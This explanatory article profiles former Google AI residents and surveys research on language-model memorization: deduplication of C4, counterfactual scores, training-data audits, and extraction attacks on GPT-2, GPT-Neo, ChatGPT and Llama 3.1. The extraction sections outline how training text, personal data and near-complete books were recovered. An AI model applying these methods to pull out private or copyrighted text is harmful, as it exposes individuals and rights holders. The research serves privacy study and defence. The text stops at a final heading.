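# Google AI Residency alumni on memorization, privacy and training data in language models

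## The researchers and what they mean by memorization

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. They can sometimes reproduce pieces of that text word for word, which researchers call memorization. This matters in practice because web text contains people's addresses and phone numbers, as well as copyrighted books and articles. Katherine Lee, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Colin Raffel, who all trained in the Google AI Residency, have worked on the problem. They did nearly all of this work with people who were not residents, including Nicholas Carlini, Daphne Ippolito, Florian Tramèr and A. Feder Cooper.

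### The residency and its alumni

Google created the Google AI Residency in 2015 as the Google Brain Residency, named after its deep learning research team. Google Research's *Google AI Residency Program* describes a 12-month research training role, similar to a year in a master's or doctoral program, in which residents read papers, worked on projects under rotating mentors and tried to publish. Residents did not need a background in the field. One had a doctorate in epidemiology, and another had dropped out of college to start a company. The first class, in 2016, had 27 members, according to Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018). By late 2019 the program had nearly 100 residents in nine locations, according to Meckley's *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (2019).

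Lee was a resident in 2017–2018 and then stayed at Google. *Writing a Google AI Residency Cover Letter* (Lee and Eysenbach, 2019), a guide for applicants published on Raffel's blog, gives the dates of her residency. On her own page, Lee lists her years at Google as 2017 to 2025, the last two at Google DeepMind, which Google formed by merging Brain with DeepMind. She is now a researcher at OpenAI and runs the GenLaw Center, which works on the law of generative AI. Most of the papers she lists are about what models reveal of their training data.

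Choquette-Choo was an AI Resident at Google before becoming a research scientist there. He also worked in the CleverHans Lab at the Vector Institute, an AI research center in Toronto. His 2021 papers dealt with membership inference (deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data) and ways to remove an example's influence from a trained model. At Google he led privacy and security evaluations for the company's most advanced models, according to his profile from MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. He is now on OpenAI's Alignment team.

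Raffel was almost certainly in the residency's first class, that of 2016–2017. He finished his doctorate at Columbia in 2016, according to the Vector Institute's *Colin Raffel*, and in August 2017 he posted an account of his "year at Brain", which Google's residency page links to. He then worked at Google as a research scientist, took a post at the University of North Carolina, and moved to Toronto in July 2023, as he recounts in Raffel and Amad's *Everyone should have a voice in tech*. He is now an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and an associate research director at the Vector Institute.

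Raffel and Lee shared lead authorship of the paper on T5, a 2019 Google language model, with Noam Shazeer and Adam Roberts. In that paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which appeared in a journal the following year, the team set out to compare existing training methods rather than invent a new one. Their largest model had 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and models of that size need a great deal of text. So they assembled the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which holds hundreds of gigabytes of cleaned English text from the web, and released it with their code and models. C4 keeps turning up in memorization research in large part because of that release, since outsiders can check a model's output against training data only if they have the data. Lee and others later found that the cleaning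 had left many duplicates.

Sara Hooker, from the residency's 2017 class, wrote on Google's residency page that she had joined to study "algorithm transparency, security and privacy". She later became vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, where she co-wrote a study of how much pretraining data a developer can discard. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that she then co-founded Adaption Labs, a startup that aims to build AI systems that need less computing power.

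Dami Choi was a resident from June 2018 to June 2019, working on faster training and on comparing optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Choi then began a doctorate at Toronto, and has worked at the AI research lab Transluce since August 2024. Choi's work relevant to memorization came after the residency. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), written with Yonadav Shavit of Harvard and David Duvenaud of Toronto, uses traces of memorization to check a developer's claims about its training data.

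### How predicting text can lead to storing it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes the loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Some models instead learn by filling in words missing from a passage, as Roberts and Raffel (2020) explain in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, but the reasoning below applies to them too.

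For most text, a model lowers its loss most efficiently by learning regularities, because grammar and general knowledge help with millions of sentences at once. The training procedure doesn't reward copying as such, but some text has no regularities to learn. Suppose a web page gives a plumber's phone number. A model that has learned English can predict that digits will follow "call me on", but not which digits. If there are ten of them and the model can only guess, it gives the right number a probability of one in ten billion. The loss on that line will stay high until the parameters somehow store the number itself.

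Choi and colleagues measured the trace that training leaves. Their score for a training example d and a model with parameters W is

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d),

where held-out text is text of the same kind that the developer kept out of training. A positive score means that the model predicts the example better than it predicts comparable text it has never processed. They computed the score at successive checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, for GPT-2 Small and for models from the Pythia family, all of them tiny by current standards. On average the score peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on the example, and then slowly declined. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

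Choi and colleagues wanted to use the score to audit developers' claims about training data. A developer might tell a regulator that a model learned from one dataset when it had skipped part of it or used another. In their protocol, the developer hands over the data, the training code and the checkpoints, and the auditor checks whether each checkpoint shows the jump in score that the claimed data should have caused. To check for skipped data, the auditor finds the jump size that a tenth of held-out examples fall below. If the developer trained on all the claimed examples, far fewer than a tenth of them should fall below it. If 3 percent do, the developer skipped at most about 3/10, or 30 percent, of the claimed data. The auditor needs only a sample of the data for this, and the whole set of checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation used in the original training run.

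The scheme extends proof-of-learning, which Choquette-Choo helped devise in 2021, and defeats the attacks that other researchers had published against that earlier scheme. There is no proof that it would withstand a new attack, and the auditor must have full access to the data and the model. Choi and colleagues also expect it to miss a lie about only a few examples. This is a serious gap for privacy, since one person's records may make up only a few examples.

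A raised score is also much weaker evidence than recitation, because a model may predict a sentence slightly better than it otherwise would and still be unable to write it out. Most research on memorization uses a stricter standard and counts memorized sequences, which are stretches of training text that a model can reproduce exactly or almost exactly.

### Passages, facts and stock phrases

Suppose a language model's training data includes a forum post with the sentence "Our tortoise Gregor spent the whole of March under Aunt Pilar's green piano". If the model receives the first five words and writes the rest, it has memorized the sentence, since it is hard to see where else such arbitrary words could have come from.

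Suppose a user asks the same model for the capital of Portugal and it answers "Lisbon" however the question is worded. The model has learned a fact, probably from thousands of different sentences, and it may not be able to repeat any of them.

If a model completes "we apologize for any" with "inconvenience", its output matches text in the training data, but the match is very weak evidence of memorization. Anyone who has read a few business letters would write the same word without having seen that particular text.

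These cases sometimes overlap. A phone number is a fact about someone and also an exact string, so a model can learn it only by storing it. A famous line of verse appears so often in the training data that it becomes a predictable phrase for the model.

Researchers mostly keep stock phrases out of their counts by requiring a minimum match length. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including Lee and Choquette-Choo, counted a match only if it was at least 50 tokens long. To choose that threshold, they compared news articles written after the largest training datasets were created with one of those datasets. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded degenerate matches such as repeated blank space or lists of numbers.

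The 50-token rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it misses personal data that a model reproduces outside a longer copied passage, because a name with a phone number usually takes up far fewer than 50 tokens. A low count under this rule is therefore weak evidence that a model won't reveal such details.

### Why the definition changes the answer

Extraction means getting a model to output memorized training text. Nasr and colleagues define a passage x as extractable if an adversary who cannot see the training data can construct a prompt p that makes the model produce x word for word. If the adversary could see the data, they could paste a passage into the prompt, tell the model to repeat it, and declare the passage extracted.

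Discoverable extraction is a test that requires access to the training data. The tester takes a passage from that data, cuts it in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it produces the second. Nasr and colleagues call a text x "discoverably memorized" if the training data contains a prompt p followed directly by x, and Gen(p) = x, where Gen(p) is the model's output for p.

The two approaches produced very different figures. When prompted with about 50 tokens from the true beginning of a training passage, many models reproduced roughly 1 percent of their training data. An earlier extraction attack on OpenAI's GPT-2, by Carlini and eleven co-authors including Lee and Raffel, had verifiably recovered about 0.00001 percent, a difference of a factor of 100,000. The figures come from different models, so they are not directly comparable, but differences between models are unlikely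 to explain a gap that large.

Nasr and colleagues considered two explanations for why outsiders had identified so little training text in GPT-2's outputs. The true beginning of a passage might be a far better prompt than anything an outsider could come up with, or outsiders might have been getting plenty of training text without recognizing it. The GPT-2 researchers did not have the training data, so they searched for the model's outputs on Google by hand, and they said their figure for extracted text was probably a loose lower bound. When Nasr and colleagues tested models with public training data, where software could check the outputs, the second explanation proved mostly right. The GPT-2 figure was tiny largely because a few people could look up only a limited amount of text.

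Other choices also affect the measured rate of memorization. Nasr and colleagues count only exact copies, which lets them search enormous datasets quickly. A passage with one altered comma therefore counts only if a long enough stretch before or after the comma matches. The rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. If a model repeated one memorized paragraph thousands of times, a large share of its output would be copied, but it would reveal almost none of its training data. Nasr and colleagues treat discoverable extraction as an upper bound, but the test uses only one kind of prompt, the true beginning of a passage. A model may fail to continue a passage from there and still produce it in response to a different prompt.

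The most useful definition depends on who is asking. A publisher that suspects a model has memorized one of its books has the text and can prompt the model with the opening of any page, so discoverable extraction fits its situation well. Someone whose phone number is in the training data is more likely to worry about what a stranger, who has to guess the prompt, could extract from the model.

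## Experiments that change the training data

An extraction test can show that a trained model has memorized a passage, but not why. The passage may have appeared hundreds of times in the training data, or it may have been easy to learn. To separate such causes, researchers train models on different versions of the same data and compare the results. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies deploy.

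*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) used this approach to study repeated text. Lee and Ippolito were joint first authors, and their co-authors were Andrew Nystrom, Chiyuan Zhang, Douglas Eck, Chris Callison-Burch and Carlini.

### Finding repeated text

The creators of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs, but much repetition remained. One 61-word sentence, a garbled pitch for wedding designs, appeared 61,036 times. Other repeats came from templates, such as a travel site's flight pages that differed only in cities and dates. A search for identical pages misses both kinds, because the wedding sentence appears on pages that otherwise differ and the flight pages never match exactly. Lee and colleagues therefore built two tools for deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text before training.

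The first tool finds exact repeats. Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long, so the tool uses a suffix array, which lists the starting positions of a text's suffixes in alphabetical order. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end. The suffixes of "banana", in alphabetical order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so its suffix array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The neighbors "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word, at positions 4 and 2.

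For C4, the software joined all the documents into one string, built its suffix array and scanned the array once for adjacent entries that shared at least 50 tokens. Building the array took less than 12 hours on one 96-core machine. Nasr and colleagues later used the same 50-token minimum.

The second tool uses a method called MinHash to find near matches. It breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Calculating s for every pair of documents would again take too long, so MinHash compares short fingerprints instead.

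To make a fingerprint, the software uses a hash function to turn each five-word sequence into an effectively random number, and keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is s. This is because the smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and the two minimums agree only if that sequence is in both. The software repeats this with 9,000 hash functions and sorts the results into 450 groups of 20. It flags a pair of documents if all 20 numbers match in at least one group. A given group matches with probability s^20, and all 450 groups fail to match with probability (1 − s^20)^450, so

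P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − s^20)^450.

At a similarity of 0.5, s^20 is about one in a million and the probability of a flag is about 0.0004. That probability rises to 0.30 at a similarity of 0.7 and to 0.995 at 0.8. The software then calculates each flagged pair's true similarity, followed by its edit similarity, which falls as more changes are needed to turn one document into the other. Both must exceed 0.8 for the pair to count as duplicates, so flagging a pair with a similarity of 0.7 only adds computing time.

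Near matching identified 3.04 percent of the training documents in C4 as near-duplicates, and 13.63 percent of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The largest cluster of near-duplicates in C4 contained 250,933 pages. Exact matching removed 7.18 percent of C4's tokens.

### Training on three versions of C4

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicates, and one on C4 without exact repeats. They trained each model for about two passes through its data. They then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted a token as copied if it was in a run of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data.

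| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The paper's main result is a tenfold reduction in copying. That matches the figures after one pass, but after two passes the model trained without near-duplicates copied only about six times less than the original. With one large model per dataset, small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between the first row and the other two is far too large for that.

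The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of documents from C4. When prompted with duplicated training text, the model trained on the original data closely matched the true continuation more than 40 percent of the time. The other two models also copied more after these prompts than after prompts from unique text. The researchers suggested that stricter deduplication might be necessary.

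Duplicates also distort the tests that developers use to compare models, so the model with the best score may be the one that memorized most. About 4.6 percent of the documents in C4's validation set, which is held back for testing, had a near-duplicate in the training set. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Transformer-XL, an existing model trained on a different dataset, had a perplexity of 10.11 on test examples with near-duplicates in its training data and 23.58 on unique ones.

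The experiments covered only English text and counted all copied text the same way, whether it was a phone number, a common phrase or a famous quotation. Much of it looked harmless to the researchers. The tenfold reduction is therefore weak evidence about how much less personal data a model trained on deduplicated text would reveal. Lee and colleagues also warned that deduplication may remove attributions, which often repeat from page to page. They added that deduplication alone is not enough to remove sensitive data such as passwords and medical records.

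### Does deduplication make models worse?

Lee and colleagues reported "no observed disadvantages" to deduplication, but wrote that they had not investigated its negative consequences. Their main evidence was perplexity. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted C4's validation set about as well as the model trained on the original data, and one of them did better on Wikipedia text.

Muennighoff, Rush and seven colleagues, with Raffel as last author, got a less favorable result in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They removed every C4 document that shared a 100-character passage with any other, which left 21 billion of about 178 billion tokens. Models trained on the remaining text had a higher loss on C4's original validation set than models trained on the original C4.

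Muennighoff and colleagues blamed the validation set, which still contained the kinds of repeated text they had removed from the training data. Models trained on ordinary C4 had probably memorized those sequences, so they predicted them well. The 2021 experiment supports this explanation, since models trained on deduplicated data did as well as the one trained on the original data on validation documents with no near-duplicates, and clearly worse on documents that had duplicates in the training set.

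Duplicates in the validation text probably explain much, but perhaps not all, of the higher loss. The 2023 team removed far more text than Lee and colleagues had, and may have removed whole types of document as well as duplicates. They measured loss only on unfiltered validation text, so their result can't separate the two effects.

They also tested their models on 19 language tasks, where memorizing C4's boilerplate should help much less. For models with 4.2 billion parameters, strict deduplication of C4 lowered the average score from 22.2 to 20.5. On OSCAR, a noisier collection of web text, a looser version of the filter raised it from 21.4 to 22.8. The fall on C4 comes almost entirely from two tasks, one of which has only 56 questions. Without them, the average falls only from 23.0 to 22.7. The C4 result is therefore weak evidence that deduplication does harm, especially as the researchers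 trained only one deduplicated model of each size. Together, the results suggest that deduplication helps performance mainly when the data is messy.

The main subject of the paper was what developers should do when they run out of new text. After training more than 400 models, the team fitted a formula for the value of repeated data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, D′ is the equivalent amount of fresh text and R* is about 15.4. By this formula, four passes through a dataset are worth about 3.7 passes through fresh text, while an unlimited number would be worth only 16.4. In one direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens finished with a loss just 0.5 percent higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. Repeating a whole dataset a few times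 is therefore cheap in terms of performance. It can still increase copying.

### From one copy to many

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how copying rises with repetition by counting how often each 100-character passage occurred in a model's training data and in its output. On average, passages that occurred ten times in the training data came up about 1,000 times as often in the output as passages that occurred once, compared with ten times as often if copying were proportional to frequency. The models very rarely reproduced passages that had occurred only once.

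Doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled how often a small model with 117 million parameters reproduced training text, regardless of how many copies of that text were in the dataset.

Kandpal and colleagues then generated a million texts from each of two models that Lee's team had trained. The model trained on original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from the training data, and the one trained without exact repeats produced 68,090, about 20 times fewer. Deduplication also weakened two of the three membership inference methods they tried. The third, which compares the model's perplexity on a text with another model's, worked almost as well as before. The few training passages that a deduplicated model reproduces may therefore still be recognizable as training data.

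The comparison between one copy and ten is weakened by the fact that nobody assigned the number of copies at random. Frequently repeated web text tends to be boilerplate, which may be easier to learn for reasons other than repetition. The comparison between the two C4 models avoids much of this problem because the researchers changed the data themselves.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, looked at what a model learns from a single document. The other authors were Lee, Matthew Jagielski, Tramèr and Carlini. Their measure compares models that trained on a document x with models that did not:

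mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)].

S and S′ are random subsets of the dataset, where S includes x and S′ does not. A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model trained on S. M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly, given the true text before each one, and E is an average over many models. If models trained on a forum post predict 80 percent of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 30 percent, the post scores 0.5.

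For each of three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in the dataset. Training two models for every document would have taken far too much compute.

An old press release in capital letters had a counterfactual score of 0.65, while a stock-options article written from a template had a score of 0.04. Models trained without the options article were still trained on others almost identical to it, so its absence made little difference. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). A page that appears thousands of times can therefore be very easy to extract and still have a counterfactual score near zero.

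The score is useful for finding documents whose details a model could have learned from nowhere else, such as a news report of a minor event. Like Choi and colleagues' score, it doesn't show that a model can recite the document. The models were also very small, with about 112 million parameters, and were trained for 60 passes through their data, far more than usual. The scores may not carry over to large models, but the definition is still used, for example in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

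### Effects beyond copying

The choice of training data also affects what a model knows and how it writes. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on altered versions of C4 and of the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources. Lee and Ippolito were among the 11 authors. The team first removed near-duplicates from both datasets with the 2021 method, then varied the age of the text, its sources or how it was filtered.

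Models did worse on tasks whose text came from a different period than their pretraining data, whether earlier or later. Substantial finetuning, which is further training on examples of the task, did not eliminate this drop in performance. An older model may therefore look worse than a newer one partly because the test uses more recent text.

Removing low-quality web text improved the models' performance on most tasks, even though they had less to learn from, but it also made them produce more toxic text. Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text but perform worse on most tasks. Quality and toxicity were both scored by automatic classifiers, which sometimes mislabel ordinary writing.

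Documents in the Pile scored higher for quality than those in C4 but contained more names, addresses and email addresses. Books had some of the best text and the most personal data of any source. A developer who selects for good writing may unintentionally increase the amount of personal data in the training set.

*When Less is More* (2023), from Hooker's group at Cohere, studied pruning pretraining data, or discarding the less useful part. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They scored C4 with a simple model of Wikipedia text and kept the quarter that the model predicted best. This raised the average task score of a model with 4.2 billion parameters from 22.2 to 25.3, but made almost no difference to a model with 2.8 billion.

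Pruning may also remove facts that appear on only a few pages. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng, Roberts, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more of these documents. The researchers estimated that models would have to grow by "many orders of magnitude" to do well on questions with little support in the data. Letting a model look up documents while answering reduced the problem. The link between document count and accuracy appears to be at least partly causal, since *CoLoTa* (2025), a paper on questions about obscure subjects, describes the study as finding both correlational and causal relationships.

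Repetition therefore helps a model learn facts but also makes copying more likely. Deduplication removes repeated wording, so when many writers have stated a fact in their own words, most of those statements stay in the data.

### Planted text in larger models

The early studies did not settle whether the number of copies matters in itself or only relative to the rest of the data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HUBBLE* with new models from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Their main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with added passages, including book extracts, biographies and test questions.

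The team chose at random how many times each added passage would appear, from zero to 256. They also removed existing documents that matched the additions, so that the counts would be accurate. Random assignment solves the problem with the 2022 comparison, because passages with many copies were no simpler on average than passages with few. The additions made up 0.08 percent of the smaller dataset.

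The 8-billion-parameter model memorized the added text less well on nearly every test when it trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, with the number of copies unchanged. Wei and colleagues concluded that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset. Ten copies may be dangerous in a small dataset but not in one many times larger, so no fixed number of copies is safe for every model. Larger models also needed fewer copies to memorize text.

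A second pass through a dataset increased copying in the 2022 study even though it left every relative frequency unchanged, so relative frequency is not the only factor. Timing also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters, each given the added text during only one part of training. The finished model had not memorized the text, by their tests, if it appeared only in the first quarter. When the text appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more of it than when the copies were spread throughout training. They recommend that developers put sensitive text early in training and dilute it with more data.

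This advice is promising but needs testing at larger scale. Even 500 billion tokens is far less than the 15 trillion used to train Meta's commercial model Llama 3. The tests also give only a lower bound on what a model has memorized. When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of its contents could infer the missing details from the 8-billion-parameter model with almost perfect accuracy, but an attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

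In another experiment, the team replaced the repeated biographies with paraphrases, and the models still learned the personal details. When the number of copies was high, an attacker who had only a name was more successful against the larger model if it had been trained on paraphrases rather than exact copies. Software that looks for repeated wording would probably miss many of those paraphrases.

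## Extracting training text from finished models

Outsiders can't retrain a company's model on altered data, but they can study the finished model's outputs. To extract training text, they also need a way to tell which outputs are copies.

### The GPT-2 attack

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes the attack on GPT-2 in which Lee and Raffel took part. OpenAI had released the model but not the 40 gigabytes of web text used to train it. The team generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, a third of them starting from a few words of web text, and then had to guess which samples contained memorized passages.

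Models usually predict memorized text well, so the team first picked the samples with the lowest perplexity. These were mostly software licenses, other very common text, and samples that repeated one phrase. Comparing GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of predictability worked better. One such measure was how much zlib, a standard compression program, could compress the text. Zlib compresses repetitive text very well, so a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib can barely compress is a good candidate for memorized text.

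The researchers ranked the samples in 18 ways, took 100 from near the top of each ranking and searched for the resulting 1,800 candidates on the web. OpenAI then checked them against the training data. This confirmed 604 different memorized passages, about a third of the candidates. The best method combined web-text openings with the zlib comparison, and 67 percent of its candidates were memorized.

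News accounted for 109 of the passages, and log files and error reports for 79. Others contained licenses, source code, web addresses and religious texts. Forty-six passages that weren't news named people, and 32 passages contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the text was no longer on the pages it came from.

GPT-2 memorized a random string of 87 characters that appeared in only one training document. The document contained the string ten times, and GPT-2 made about 12 passes through its data, so it had trained on the string about 120 times.

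The output also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits of pi when given "3.14159" and the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159".

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues measured discoverable extraction in four GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile, ranging from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a training passage and counted a success only if the model reproduced those 50 tokens exactly.

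A random sample of the Pile would contain almost no heavily repeated text, so the team included passages from every level of repetition, up to about 900 copies. They found three roughly logarithmic trends, in which multiplying the quantity by a given factor adds about the same number of percentage points each time.

- **Model size:** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages extracted by 19 percentage points.
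- **Repetition:** Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies in the training data, but often reproduced those with hundreds.
- **Prompt length:** The largest model completed 33 percent of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token prompt.

To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the team gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of them, against 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so guessing explains only a small part of the result. The percentages are high because the sample was full of repeated text. From a random sample, the team estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1 percent of the Pile.

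Within other model families, larger models also memorized more, but size was a much less reliable guide to memorization across families. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had deduplicated their data and used only part of the Pile, and the team could not tell which difference mattered.

The team also tested the models from Lee's deduplication experiment. The model trained without exact repeats completed 1.2 percent of the passages that had fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, while the model trained on the full dataset completed 3.6 percent. Deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspected that the software had missed altered copies of the most common passages.

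### Open models and ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and checked the output automatically with software. They recovered between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token training sequences per model. The totals depend on how much text an attacker generates. GPT-Neo's largest model yielded more than 30 million sequences after the team generated 500 times as much text. A smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, had at first appeared to memorize more, but it ran out of new sequences sooner.

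The researchers compared this attack with discoverable extraction on the largest GPT-Neo model. The attack recovered 1,799 (36 percent) of the 5,010 passages that the model completed in the discoverable extraction test. It also recovered 618 passages that the test had missed, so the test doesn't give a strict upper bound on what an attack can recover.

ChatGPT was harder to study because OpenAI keeps its training data secret. The researchers combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of web text and looked for outputs that shared at least 50 tokens with it. They spent $200 on queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and recovered more than 10,000 different passages. Some passages were complete poems or paragraphs from novels, and the longest had over 4,000 characters. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal data, and 16.9 percent contained some that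 also appeared in the web text.

A match with public web text doesn't prove that OpenAI used that copy, but the method is more likely to miss memorized text than to wrongly flag text as memorized. The researchers searched the web by hand for text from 494 outputs and found matches for 150, while the nine-terabyte collection contained matches for only 70. Their estimate that ChatGPT had memorized hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences is much more speculative, because it assumes that further queries would keep producing new text as they did for GPT-Neo.

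The attack worked only on that model, and the team gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. They also gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, and it completed only 3.5 percent of them. A related OpenAI model not designed for conversation completed 75 percent. A chatbot can therefore do well on this standard test and still have memorized a lot of text.

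### The probability of extraction

All of these prefix tests had a yes-or-no result for each passage. The model chose the most probable token at every step, so its output never varied. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, and a user can ask the same question many times. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, including Lee, Choquette-Choo and Cooper, 2024) therefore measured the probability of getting a passage.

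In one example, a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation. It ranked the correct next token second, so its output diverged from the original text and failed the standard test. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole continuation, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

Let q be the probability that one sample contains the passage. A single sample misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of getting the passage at least once is therefore

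P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 0.001, one attempt will almost certainly fail. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. For a 90 percent chance, the attacker needs 2,302 attempts, the smallest n for which 0.999^n is at most 0.1.

Researchers can calculate q without generating thousands of samples. They give the model the whole passage and multiply together the probabilities it assigns to each token of the continuation. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't have to generate text from left to right.

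Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. The standard test extracted 1.3 percent of them from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, while repeated sampling could extract up to 9.04 percent. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also tried emails from outside the training data. With 500,000 attempts per email, 4.4 percent of the training emails had at least a 90 percent chance of being reproduced, compared with only 0.3 percent of the others.

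The standard test can overstate the risk from someone who makes only a few attempts. With fewer than 17 attempts per email, less than 1.3 percent of the emails had at least a 50 percent chance of being reproduced by the model.

### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* to measure how much of a particular book a model had memorized. None of the residency alumni was an author. The team tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training.

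The software took a stretch of 100 tokens, used the first half as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with the second half. It repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book. A character counted as covered if it was in any continuation with a probability of at least 0.1 percent.

Most models had memorized very little of most books. But in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, coverage reached about 96 percent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49 percent for *The Alchemist*. When the researchers raised the threshold to 1 percent, the model's coverage was still 91 percent for *Harry Potter*, but less than 0.4 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta.

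These differences disappear in averages. The extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6 percent. The researchers chose half of the 200 books by hand and included many popular titles, so the sample can't show how common heavy memorization is. Famous books are also widely quoted online, so repetition probably explains some of the pattern.

The test keeps supplying genuine text, so high coverage doesn't by itself mean that anyone can get the whole book. The team therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of *Harry Potter* and, as it continued from its own output, the chapter headings. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

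Chance can't explain these results. In a novel published after the model was trained, the team found no continuation with a probability of even one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

### Can a model complete text it never trained on?

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, challenged the inference that text a model writes must have been in its training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete. They then deleted those sequences from the data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of them.

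Most of these sequences had survived as near-duplicates or shorter fragments. Others were simple patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 percent. In another experiment, they built training data that shared no long run of words with a chosen text and still got a model to reproduce it. They needed the text to build that data, so the model did receive the information, but in a form that a search for exact matches would miss.

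Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, replied that a model trained on a near-duplicate has in effect trained on the text. This persuasively defends using extraction as evidence of memorization. But the 2025 result is still a serious problem for a developer who claims, because an exact search found no copy, that a model never trained on a text.

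### The limits of membership inference

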